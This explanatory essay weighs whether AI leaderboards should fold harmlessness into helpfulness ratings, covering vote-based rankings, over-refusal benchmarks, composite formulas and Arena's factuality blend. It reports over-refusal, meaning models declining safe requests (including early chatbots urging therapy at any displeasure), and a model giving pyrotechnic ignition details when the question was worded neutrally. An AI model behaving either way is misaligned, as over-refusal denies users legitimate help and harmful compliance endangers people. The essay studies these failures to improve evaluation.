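# Whether to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into a single headline model rating

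## What do helpfulness and harmlessness ratings measure, and why combine them?

Public leaderboards rank AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On one of the most widely cited, run by Arena (formerly LMArena, and originally a research project called Chatbot Arena), visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes produce a ranking. Such a ranking mostly reflects helpfulness, meaning how well a model's answers do what the user wanted. Harmlessness is how reliably a model avoids answers or actions that would cause harm. Testers don't always measure it, and when they do, they use different tools and publish the results elsewhere.

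A leaderboard's headline rating is the single number or rank it shows first and other people quote. The question is whether that rating should include harmlessness as well as helpfulness and, if so, what rule should combine them.

### Where the two terms come from

The pairing goes back to the AI company Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed to count an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant, on their account, makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, asks for details it lacks, and steers an ill-informed request towards a better one. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to aid in a dangerous act such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. (Honesty, which they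 thought more objective than the other two, mostly drops out of the debate about leaderboards.)

In Askell and colleagues' definition of helpfulness, the assistant should attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful". Under this definition, giving good instructions for a bomb would not make a model more helpful. Most later uses of the word drop this condition, and the question of merging two scores arises only without it. Askell and colleagues also wrote that what counts as harmful varies across people, cultures and contexts, and that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how harm is defined.

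A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected data on both qualities for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They paid crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first batch had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and when they later checked a sample, they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

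Bai and colleagues then trained preference models, programs that predict which of two responses a person would choose. A model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, so the two qualities were negatively related in these data rather than just independent. Presumably, when someone asks for something harmful, the response that looks most helpful is usually the one a safety tester would mark down. But the two qualities don't always conflict. Preference models trained on both kinds of data learned to favour help where it was appropriate and polite refusal where it wasn't, and larger models did this better than small ones.

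The same project also had the opposite problem. At an earlier stage, many of its chat models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to how easily a model can score well on harmlessness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough, and it takes far less skill than being useful. The resulting fault is called over-refusal, which means declining a request that is safe to answer.

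### How votes become a rating

According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to Arena's site types a prompt and sees answers from "Model A" and "Model B" side by side. The visitor can pick either answer, call it a draw, or reject both, and learns which models wrote them only after voting. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons because a large crowd would struggle to apply one grading scheme consistently. As a result, each voter decides individually what "better" means.

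To get from votes to a ranking, the site's operators fit a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one rating per competitor. If models X and Y have ratings x and y, then

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

and the fitting procedure looks for the set of ratings under which the recorded votes are most probable. Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding the same amount to every rating changes nothing. The site at first used online Elo, the chess system that updates ratings after each game. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a progress post from the research group that then ran it, the team announced the switch to Bradley-Terry and said the new ratings were significantly more stable.

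Suppose X wins 640 of 1,000 votes against Y. The odds are 640 to 360, or 1.78, and X's rating is higher by the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.575. One unit is about 174 points on the chess scale, so X leads Y by 100 points. If Y wins 600 of 1,000 votes against a third model, Z, then Y leads Z by 0.405, or 70 points. X should therefore lead Z by 170 points and win about 73% of the votes between them, even if no visitor has compared the two.

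Arena publishes each model's score with a raw rank, which is the model's place in the list, and a rank spread, which gives the best and worst places it could hold given the statistical uncertainty. People quote the score and the raw rank. Arena has made additions, including corrections for known voting biases and, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a separate Alignment Index since October 2026. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* bases eligibility for the main list on public availability and a minimum of 1,000 votes, with no safety requirement.

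### How testers score harmlessness

Harmlessness tests usually give every model the same fixed list of prompts and measure two error rates. The unsafe compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts on which the model gives the harmful help, and the over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that it declines. Both are needed because a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score on unsafe compliance alone.

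XSTest, a set of 450 prompts by Röttger and colleagues, tests for this problem. It pairs safe prompts that sound dangerous (such as a question about killing a frozen computer process) with unsafe prompts that look similar. A model that reacts to alarming words will either refuse safe prompts or answer unsafe ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry covers 81 models and lists the test as saturated, which normally means that scores are clustered near the top and no longer separate the better models.

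OR-Bench works on the same principle but has many more prompts, about 80,000. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* entry tests 26 models, all now old, on a small released portion of 150 sensitive but benign prompts and 150 toxic ones. A model earns a mark for each benign prompt it answers and each toxic prompt it refuses. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.92, and Claude 2.1 and the largest Llama 2 model scored lowest, at 0.50. A model would score exactly 0.50 if it refused every prompt or if it answered every prompt. Because the total doesn't show which error a model makes, the rates of refusing benign prompts and answering toxic ones need to be reported separately before anyone considers combining them with helpfulness.

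The OR-Bench scores depend on a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, which may count a response as a refusal even if the model apologises and then helps. Both tests also cover only text, so they miss harm that a model might do by taking actions on a computer.

### Why a preference vote is no harmlessness score

If voters dislike dangerous answers and vote against them, the preference rating might already reflect harmlessness. In that case, there would be no need to merge in a separate harmlessness rating.

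A rating built from votes mostly can't measure harmlessness, because most votes have nothing to do with harm. Chiang and colleagues ran an automatic moderation filter over the requests on their site, and it flagged 3% as unsafe. The filter surely missed some, but the great majority of votes are on prompts that a careful model and a careless one would both answer.

Chatbot Arena voters tend to penalize refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used a trained classifier to sort the responses in 49,938 comparisons by type. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons (the rest were losses or ties). Technical refusals, such as "I do not have access to real time data", won 16%. Ethical refusals, in which the model declined for reasons of safety, law or propriety, won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. The penalty remained after Pasch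 adjusted for which models were competing and for response length.

Some of that penalty is deserved. About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that a moderation filter did not flag, and Pasch mentions lighthearted jokes and cheating in video games among them. Voters who penalize a model for declining those prompts are penalizing over-refusal, which is a real defect. On prompts that the filter did flag, the win rate of ethical refusals rose from 7% to 11%, so voters seem to make a small allowance for justified refusals.

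Pasch's data come from self-selected visitors and long-since-replaced models, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, notes that the vote counts are not causally adjusted. Kireyev's own method comes closer to measuring cause and effect. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Using logs of risky prompts sent to 15 models, Kireyev compared what users did next in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. Dislike of refusals therefore seems real but not universal, and it differs between groups of users.

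Voters also respond to how a model declines or raises concerns. In Pasch's data, responses that raised an ethical concern but still tackled the task won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for outright refusals, and longer refusals did better than short ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that adding an explanation to an infrequent refusal raised participants' average satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91, though they still preferred made-up answers to refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) is more worrying for anyone who wants to judge safety from human reactions, because a harmlessness test has to depend on whether a request is harmful or innocent. It found that the way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent accounted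 for 0.04%.

Suppose two equally good models each win half of their votes against the other, ignoring ties. If one starts to refuse the 3% of prompts that are dangerous and loses all of those votes, its share falls to 48.5% and its rating drops by about 10 points. If it instead refused a fifth of all prompts, most of them safe, and lost all of those votes, its share would fall to 40% and its rating would drop by about 70 points. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the usual complaint needs qualifying. Voting rightly penalizes heavy over-refusal far more than justified refusals. But it has no way to reward justified refusals, so a model that becomes much safer on dangerous prompts gains nothing in the ranking and may slip a place or two among close rivals.

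### The decision and a running example

The basic case for merging is that buyers, journalists and developers quote the headline rating, but a model's conduct on dangerous requests currently has almost no effect on it, or slightly affects it in the wrong direction. There may also be commercial stakes. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same site to model how moderation policies affect the market shares of competing models. The basic case against merging is that helpfulness and harmlessness have no common unit. Somebody has to decide how to weigh one against the other, and readers of the merged rating may never learn the weighting.

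Leaderboard operators have four main options:

- They can publish a composite score, one number computed from both measures with a chosen weight on each.
- They can show both scores side by side and mark the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model matches or beats on both measures while beating them on at least one.
- They can set a safety gate, a minimum harmlessness score that a model must reach before it gets a rank.
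- They can give safety lexical priority, ranking models by harmlessness and using helpfulness only to break ties.

We can compare these rules using five invented models, each scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and harmlessness, where higher is better. Helpfulness can be thought of as a preference rating rescaled to that range. Harmlessness is the share of harmful prompts on which the model gives no harmful help, so over-refusal lowers helpfulness but not harmlessness.

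| Model (invented) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Rank by helpfulness | Rank by harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.55 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.78 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.99 | 5 | 1 |

Model A would rank first on a preference leaderboard, although it gives harmful help on nearly half of the harmful prompts. Model E is safe mainly because it refuses almost everything. The five models make ten pairs, and in nine of them one model is more helpful and the other more harmless. In the tenth, B is better than D on both ratings.

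## What happens when the two scores are combined by formula?

The simplest composite score is a weighted average. The leaderboard's operator chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, leaves the rest for harmlessness, and computes

score = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes ranking AI systems by the arithmetic mean of their scores as the prevailing approach. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) names several well-known test suites that do this by default, and notes the objection that an improvement on one task may not be comparable to an improvement on another. The objection has more force for helpfulness and harmlessness, which differ from each other much more than the tests of ability those suites average.

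### The weight is an exchange rate

The weight determines how large a loss in harmlessness a gain in helpfulness can offset. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, a gain of one point (0.01) in helpfulness offsets a loss of w/(1 − w) points in harmlessness. That is one point at w = 0.5 and three points at w = 0.75.

Among the five invented models, A is 8 points more helpful than B and 25 points less harmless. A therefore beats B only if a point of helpfulness counts for more than 25/8, or about 3.1, points of harmlessness, which means a helpfulness weight above 0.76. B is 14 points more helpful than C and 15 points less harmless, so B beats C at any weight above 0.52. C is 40 points more helpful than E and only 4 points less harmless, so C beats E at any weight above 0.09. E therefore ranks first below 0.09, C from 0.09 to 0.52, B from 0.52 to 0.76, and A above 0.76. D can't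 rank first at any weight, because B is better on both measures. Changing only the weight can put any of the other four models first.

On 1,000 harmful prompts, B gives harmful help 200 times and A 450 times. An operator who sets the helpfulness weight at 0.8 accepts 250 more harmful answers in exchange for 0.08 more on the helpfulness scale, a trade-off that sounds much milder when described as "80% helpfulness, 20% safety".

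This problem is familiar to people who build indexes that rank countries. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide for them, calls weights "essentially value judgements" and warns that people who set them usually have importance in mind, when in an average they express trade-offs. It also warns that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and one that can hide the lack of any basis for choosing. In the running example, equal weights put C first with 0.825 against B's 0.820. An operator who settled on 50/50 for want of a better idea would be picking C over B, and a shift of two percentage points in the weight would reverse the result. (Arena, which has put a 25% weight on factuality, has had to make a similar kind of choice.)

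Sometimes the weights matter less than this. The OECD compares five ways of weighting an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland comes first, or joint first, under all five, while Korea moves between second and sixth. A leaderboard operator can run the same check before publishing. A model that wins under every reasonable weighting deserves first place, but the invented set has no such model.

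### Compensation, and formulas that limit it

The weighted average allows full compensation, meaning a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other, at the same rate however low the second score falls. At equal weights, a model with 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness gets 0.75, the same as a model with 0.75 on both. The OECD illustrates this with two imaginary countries scored on four indicators. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, the other scores 6 on everything, and both average 6.

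The usual remedy is to multiply instead of add. The weighted geometric mean is

score = helpfulness^w × harmlessness^(1 − w)

which at equal weights is the square root of the two scores multiplied together. A zero on either measure makes the whole score zero. Under this rule the lopsided country in the OECD example scores 2.14 and the even one still scores 6.

The geometric mean also gives a developer a stronger reason than the plain average does to improve a model's weaker score. If model A's harmlessness, its weaker score, rises by 0.05, its equal-weight geometric mean rises by 0.032. The same increase in helpfulness raises the geometric mean by only 0.019. The plain average rises by 0.025 in either case.

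Another argument for multiplying is that adding treats each measure's contribution as independent of the other's. The OECD gives a case where that assumption fails. In laboratory experiments, several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Helpfulness and harmlessness may interact in a similar way, since harmful instructions from a very capable model are probably more dangerous than those from a poor one. If so, a shortfall in harmlessness should count for more as helpfulness rises, as it does under the geometric mean.

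Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, chose a different formula for a public ranking that combines safety with capability. They started from the ideal point, where both scores equal 1, and measured how far each model falls short of it. With x and y as the two scores,

score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

Li and colleagues compared this with the simple average and the root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2). The root mean square is unsuitable if the aim is balance, because squaring gives more weight to the higher score. A model with 1 on one measure and 0 on the other gets 0.71 from the root mean square, 0.50 from the average, 0.29 from the distance formula and 0 from the geometric mean.

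A little algebra shows exactly what the distance formula penalizes. If m is the average of the two scores and d is the gap between them, the formula is the same as

score = 1 − √((1 − m)² + (d/2)²)

so it takes the ordinary average and marks it down for the gap. Model C has the best average of the five, but its gap of 0.25 pulls it down to 0.785. B's gap is only 0.04, and it keeps almost all of its average.

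| Model (invented) | Average | Geometric mean | Distance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.735 | 0.711 | 0.677 |
| B | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.819 |
| C | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.785 |
| D | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| E | 0.645 | 0.545 | 0.505 |

Libra-Leaderboard's formula weights its two measures equally. Using a weighted average of the squared shortfalls instead of a plain one would allow unequal weights. The next table gives the range of helpfulness weights over which each model ranks first.

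| Winner | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean | Weighted distance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | below 0.09 | below 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| C | 0.09 to 0.52 | 0.05 to 0.49 | 0.01 to 0.37 |
| B | 0.52 to 0.76 | 0.49 to 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| A | above 0.76 | above 0.80 | above 0.89 |

The distance formula more than doubles the range of weights over which B wins, so the exact weight matters less. But it does this by favoring balanced models, and readers are less likely to notice a preference built into the formula than they would a weight.

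The plain average has the opposite bias. Suppose a sixth model scores 0.77 on helpfulness and 0.86 on harmlessness. It scores between B and C on both measures, and no other model scores higher on both. Yet it ranks below B or C at every weight, because its scores fall slightly below the straight line between theirs. The distance formula would put it first at a helpfulness weight of 0.37. Someone who wants a good all-round model could miss this one if the leaderboard published only weighted averages.

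All of these formulas still let a gain on one score make up for a loss on the other. The OECD describes the geometric mean as an in-between solution and says that neither adding nor multiplying is suitable if no gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another. An operator who holds that view about safety needs a different kind of rule, such as a safety gate or lexical priority.

### Libra-Leaderboard in practice

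Libra-Leaderboard is probably the clearest attempt to merge helpfulness and harmlessness in a public ranking. Its first release covered 26 models from 14 organizations, all now old. Li and colleagues assembled 57 safety datasets and sorted them into four kinds of task: openly risky requests, adversarial attacks that disguise such requests, attempts to override a model's instructions, and harmless requests that an over-sensitive model might refuse. They planned to test models each quarter on a sample of the datasets and release the previous round's questions, so that developers couldn't raise their scores by training on them.

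The other half of the composite is capability, which is not quite the same as helpfulness, because a capability test measures whether a model can solve a problem, not whether people like the answer. Li and colleagues also built a Safety Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models and rate them on both helpfulness and safety, but they left its votes out of the first release because the site had just opened and had too little data.

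Libra-Leaderboard counts over-sensitivity in the safety score, whereas the running example counts over-refusal against helpfulness. In principle, this stops a model like E, which refuses almost everything, from earning a high safety score. The protection looks weak, though, because the published task list labels only two of the 57 datasets as over-sensitivity tests. (The list also includes XSTest, but under openly risky requests.) If every dataset counted equally, those two would make up 3.5% of the safety score, so a model could fail both and lose very little. The OECD handbook describes the same problem. When every indicator gets equal weight, the category with the most indicators has the most influence, even if no one intended it.

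I expect the distance formula to attract most of the debate, and it can raise a model's score even when the model loses more harmlessness than it gains in helpfulness. In MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025), an article from the Abu Dhabi university where the project is based, Haonan Li explains that the overall score penalizes discrepancies between capability and safety, and says that models should be trying to reduce the gap. Model C scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness. If its developer loosened its safeguards and the scores became 0.72 and 0.90, its plain average would fall from 0.825 to 0.810, but its distance score would rise from 0.785 to 0.790.

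That isn't necessarily a mistake. A developer never gains under the formula by making one score worse and leaving the other alone, and someone who thinks C is too cautious may welcome the trade. But it's an odd result for a leaderboard set up because others neglected safety. A symmetrical formula treats a gap in either direction as equally bad, even though a model that is more capable than it is safe may be dangerous, while one that is safer than it is capable is less useful than it might be. The gap also has no meaning unless the two scales are comparable. If the operator switched to a harder capability test, every model's capability score would fall, and a model that had looked balanced would now have a gap.

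### Nominal and effective weight

A measure's weight in the formula (its nominal weight) can be very different from its actual influence on the ranking (its effective weight). Suppose harmlessness scores run from 0.95 to 0.99 and helpfulness scores from 0.40 to 0.90. With equal weights, the difference between the most and least harmless models changes the total by 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the most and least helpful. The ranking would follow helpfulness almost everywhere, even though it would be accurate to say that harmlessness makes up half of the score. For the two ranges to affect the total equally, harmlessness would need about 93% of the weight.

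Real safety tests seem to have this problem. Stanford AIMS Lab labels both *HarmBench* and XSTest as saturated. Its *HarmBench* entry covers 81 models on 400 harmful requests about matters such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. Li and colleagues found that about a third of Libra-Leaderboard's safety tasks had an average score above 0.9. A saturation label doesn't give the exact spread of scores, so this is evidence that the problem exists but doesn't show how large it is.

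Part of the cause is that the HarmBench results come from a leaderboard that puts each harmful request to the model directly. The original version applies 16 attack methods to the requests, which should make them harder to resist. Li and colleagues also found that models did slightly worse on adversarial attacks than on openly risky requests. Harder tests would spread the scores out again. For an operator who wants safety to count, that may be a better first step than raising its nominal weight.

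I think safety shouldn't affect the ranking when the models' safety scores are close because the models really are equally safe in use. But 0.95 and 0.99 look close as success rates, while the matching failure rates are 5% and 1%. A model that gives harmful help five times as often is not obviously "about as safe".

Stretching the narrow scale also stretches the noise. On a random sample of 400 requests, a model with a true rate of 0.97 would usually score between 0.953 and 0.987. That covers most of the range from 0.95 to 0.99, so a leaderboard that magnified the differences could rank models largely by luck.

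A component's influence on the composite depends on more than its range. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, measure influence with the correlation ratio, the expected proportion by which the composite's variance would fall if that component were held fixed. They estimate it by fitting a curve to the composite scores plotted against the component. If the curve is replaced with a straight line, the measure becomes the R² of a linear regression.

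With equal weights, the straight-line version gives helpfulness an influence of 49% and harmlessness less than 2% across the five invented models. The main reason is E, whose very low helpfulness lowers its total despite its excellent harmlessness. Without E, the figures are 55% for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. They needn't add up to 100%, because the two measures overlap. Five models are far too few for a serious estimate, but the example shows that effective weight depends on which models are in the list as well as on the formula. Carefully tuned weights might therefore have a quite different effect a few months later if the list has changed.

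Becker and colleagues offer a method that searches for the nominal weights that would produce a desired pattern of influence. They also warn that negative correlations between ingredients are usually inadvisable in a composite. When researchers found such correlations in the Sustainable Society Index, they concluded that the indicators should be shown side by side on a scoreboard rather than combined. Helpfulness and harmlessness were negatively related in Bai and colleagues' data, where people judged individual responses. That relationship may not hold across current models, since a developer with better methods might improve both at once. An operator should check this on its own data before merging the scores.

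### Rescaling and averaging ranks

Preference ratings and safety scores use different scales, so an operator has to rescale at least one of them before combining them. A common method, min-max scaling, gives the worst model on each measure 0, the best 1, and the others proportional scores in between. This gives both measures the same range, but it also makes each model's score depend on the other models in the list.

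When all five invented models are included, min-max scaling followed by a plain average gives C 0.78 and B 0.72. Suppose the developer of E, which tied for last place, then withdraws it. C becomes the least helpful model left, so its scaled helpfulness drops from 0.65 to 0. B now scores 0.63 and C 0.50, which puts B ahead.

Another way to avoid the problem of units is to average the models' ranks instead of their scores. This is simple, and the OECD notes that extreme values can't distort it. In the original set, B ranks second on helpfulness and third on harmlessness, for an average of 2.5. C ranks fourth on helpfulness and second on harmlessness, for an average of 3. B is first overall.

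Two more models now enter the comparison. Both are less helpful than E, and their harmlessness scores fall between B's and C's. C beats both of them on both measures, but they push B from third to fifth on harmlessness, while C and E keep their old ranks. B's average rank worsens to 3.5, so C moves ahead of B and ties with E for first place.

The handbook gives a clearer example, in which seven indicators rank four countries and the Borda rule, which awards points based on rank, puts them in the order a, b, c, d. Removing d, the last-placed country, reverses the order of the other three. According to the handbook, such reversals can occur very often. They matter especially for AI leaderboards, where new models are added all the time. A fixed scale avoids them. If 0 and 1 mean the same thing whichever models are listed, as they do for harmlessness in the running example, adding a third model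 can't change the order of two models' weighted averages.

When a gain on one goal shouldn't make up for a loss on another, the handbook suggests comparing countries in pairs and counting how many indicators favour each. This works with dozens of indicators, but with only two, nine of the ten pairs are tied.

### Combining answer by answer

Every method so far averages each model's helpfulness and harmlessness over many prompts, then combines the two averages. These averages don't show how often a model is both helpful and harmless in the same answer. For example, if every answer is graded 0 or 1 on each quality, a model that is helpful but harmful in half of its answers and harmless but unhelpful in the rest averages 0.5 on both. So does a model that is both helpful and harmless in half of its answers and neither in the rest.

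Any formula that uses only the averages gives these two models the same score. If the operator instead multiplies helpfulness by safety for each answer and then averages the products, the first model gets 0 and the second gets 0.5. Most users would surely prefer the second. In general, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the two qualities occur together. Here the product of the averages is 0.25 for both models, and the covariance is −0.25 for the first and +0.25 for the second.

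OpenAI uses this kind of rule to train its models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method it used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply fully with requests they judged acceptable and refuse the rest, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave detailed figures when asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but refused outright when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious terms.

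Safe-completions training grades the response instead of the request. For each safety-related prompt, one grader gives the response a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with OpenAI's content policy and 0 means a severe or definite violation. Another grader gives it a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The model then learns to produce responses with a high reward, which is

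r = h × s

Multiplying two scores gives the same ranking as taking their equal-weight geometric mean, a familiar formula, but OpenAI multiplies the scores for each response before any averaging.

A response can score well on helpfulness by doing the task, or by explaining why it can't and offering safe alternatives that serve the user's underlying goal. With made-up grades, a full set of dangerous instructions might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with a good explanation and useful alternatives might get a reward of 0.6. On the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give the figures but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

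Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the product of the two scores is less strict than that. A very helpful response with a minor violation, say h = 1 and s = 0.7, scores 0.7 and beats the careful refusal, which scores 0.6. Only a safety score of 0 cancels helpfulness entirely. Above 0, helpfulness can make up for some lack of safety. Yuan and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work that mixed or reweighted the two signals, and with Safe RLHF, which treats safety as a constraint on training. The product lies somewhere between those approaches.

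In the cleaner of their two comparisons, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in the safety method. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completions version was safer where the user's intent was unclear and about as safe elsewhere, though it did slightly worse on one category of malicious prompts. Its safe responses to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. In the other comparison, GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, but those models differ in many other respects. OpenAI developed the method and ran all of these tests itself.

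For the finished models, though, Yuan and colleagues reported two numbers instead of their product: the share of responses that were safe and the average helpfulness of the safe responses. They gave separate figures for benign, ambiguous and malicious prompts. This method gives a model no credit for being helpful in a dangerous answer, and readers can still see both numbers. If safety is graded as 0 or 1, multiplying the two numbers gives the average of the answer-by-answer composite, so reporting them separately loses little information. The reviewers also judged the responses overall, choosing the one with the better balance of helpfulness and safety, and they tended to prefer the safe-completions models.

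Scoring answer by answer would first require grading the same answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Votes and safety tests now use different prompts, so nobody can tell how often a given model's answers are both helpful and harmless. Libra-Leaderboard's Safety Arena collects both kinds of rating in one place and could in principle supply the data.

The operator would also have to choose the mix of prompts, which acts as a hidden weight. On ordinary requests almost every answer is safe, so the product is just the helpfulness score. Suppose 3% of prompts are harmful, roughly the share that the moderation filter flagged on Chatbot Arena, and two models both score 0.9 for helpfulness on the rest. One gives dangerous help on every harmful prompt and scores 0 on each. The other declines them all, offers useful alternatives, and scores 0.6 on each. Their overall scores are 0.873 and 0.891.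 If half of the prompts were harmful, the scores would be 0.45 and 0.75.

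## How has Arena handled standards other than preference?

Arena had to decide three times in 2026 whether to combine different measures into one rating. In June it launched a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a command line. The ranking averaged several signs of how well the work had gone. In July Arena let visitors switch on an option that blends factual accuracy into its chat ratings. In October it began publishing alignment results on a separate leaderboard.

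The factuality adjustment is the closest thing to a precedent for merging harmlessness, because it incorporates a second standard into a rating based on votes.

### Factuality, an optional adjustment

Checking facts by hand is slow, so people who vote on chatbot answers may choose a confident answer that is wrong. Arena was especially worried about errors hidden by polished writing. It already had a correction called style control, which estimates how much formatting and length sway votes and adjusts for them, while the factuality adjustment checks the content directly.

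Arena starts with a random sample of comparisons between two models, which it calls battles. Software breaks each response into single claims that can be true or false on their own, and keeps those that can be checked on the web. For example, it would keep a claim about the president's age but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. Search agents then estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. Arena corrects these estimates using a set of claims with verified answers, so that claims rated 80% likely should turn out true about 80% of the time.

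For the launch, Arena labelled over 2 million claims. They came from about 130,000 battles in Text Arena, its ranking for ordinary chat, and 40,000 battles in Search Arena, where models can look things up. Text responses averaged five claims and search responses nearly ten. About 87% of the text claims and 89% of the search claims were true.

The next step turns each checked battle into a "factuality battle". If a and b are the average truth probabilities of the claims made by models A and B, A's result is

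outcome = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

This gives 0.5 when the averages are equal and moves towards 1 as A's lead grows, at a rate set by T. With an invented T of 0.1, a lead of 10 percentage points gives A an outcome of 0.73, and a lead of 30 points gives it 0.95.

Arena sets T so that these outcomes vary as much as the human votes do. This narrows the gap between nominal and effective weight. If T were very large, every outcome would be close to 0.5, and a 25% weight on factuality would hardly affect the ranking. But matching the variation between battles doesn't guarantee a match in the variation between models. One false claim in a five-claim response lowers its average by about 20 points, so much of the variation could be luck that cancels out over many battles.

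Using averages also favours short answers. A response with 18 true claims out of 20 loses to one with a single true claim, although it contains far more correct information. Arena relies on the votes to correct for this, and handles silence with a few special rules:

- If only one response makes checkable claims and they are true overall, the battle is a tie.
- If only one response makes checkable claims and they are false overall, that response loses.
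- If neither makes any, the battle has no effect on the factuality part of the rating.

A model therefore never loses a factuality battle by declining to answer. The third rule removes battles in which neither response contained a checkable claim, which were 24% of the Text Arena battles and 12% of the Search Arena ones.

### How the composite model blends two kinds of battle

Arena could have calculated a factuality rating and averaged it with the preference rating. Instead, it fits one set of ratings to both kinds of battle at once, using what it calls a composite Bradley-Terry model. With weight w on factuality, the fitting procedure minimizes

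(1 − w) × preference loss + w × factuality loss

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme ratings. Each loss measures how badly the ratings predict the results of one kind of battle. At w = 0 the ratings depend only on votes, and at w = 1 they depend only on factuality. The default is 0.25.

For two models, the result is easy to work out if each loss is an average over its own battles and the small penalty is ignored. The best-fitting win probability is then the weighted average of the two results. Suppose a model wins 60% of the votes against a rival but has an average factuality outcome of 0.2. Its blended share is

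0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50

so the models tie, and a preference lead of 70 points disappears. With more than two models, the ratings have to fit all the pairs together, so this calculation is only approximate for any one pair.

This result depends on averaging the losses. If the procedure added them up instead, and there were ten votes for every factuality battle, factuality's real weight in this example would be about 3%. The blended share would be 0.59, and the first model would keep most of its lead.

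Arena says that at a 25% weight, models that aren't factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". This is plausible on Arena's list because the leading models are so close, though it wouldn't hold on every possible list, since a model that lost every factuality battle could still tie with a rival by winning two thirds of the votes. In IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of the rankings for 5–11 October, 49 points separate first place from thirtieth on the overall chat leaderboard. A lead of that size means winning about 57% of the votes, and an average factuality outcome of 0.29 would cancel it.

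The same would apply to harmlessness. When preference ratings are this close, even a modest weight on a second standard can change the order at the top of the list.

### Which models moved

Arena finds that as the factuality weight rises, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall heavily. Most open-source models also fall, though Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hunyuan Hy3 do not. Most of the models voters like best lose points.

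Newer models weren't always more factual. Google's Gemini 2.5 series was still its most factual when Arena published these results, and Grok 4.1 was much less factual than an earlier Grok 4. Only OpenAI's models rose steadily in both factuality and popularity. Across all the models, Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, so fact-checking added information that the votes mostly lacked. The two measures didn't seriously conflict, which makes factuality a better candidate for a composite than a measure that conflicts with preference.

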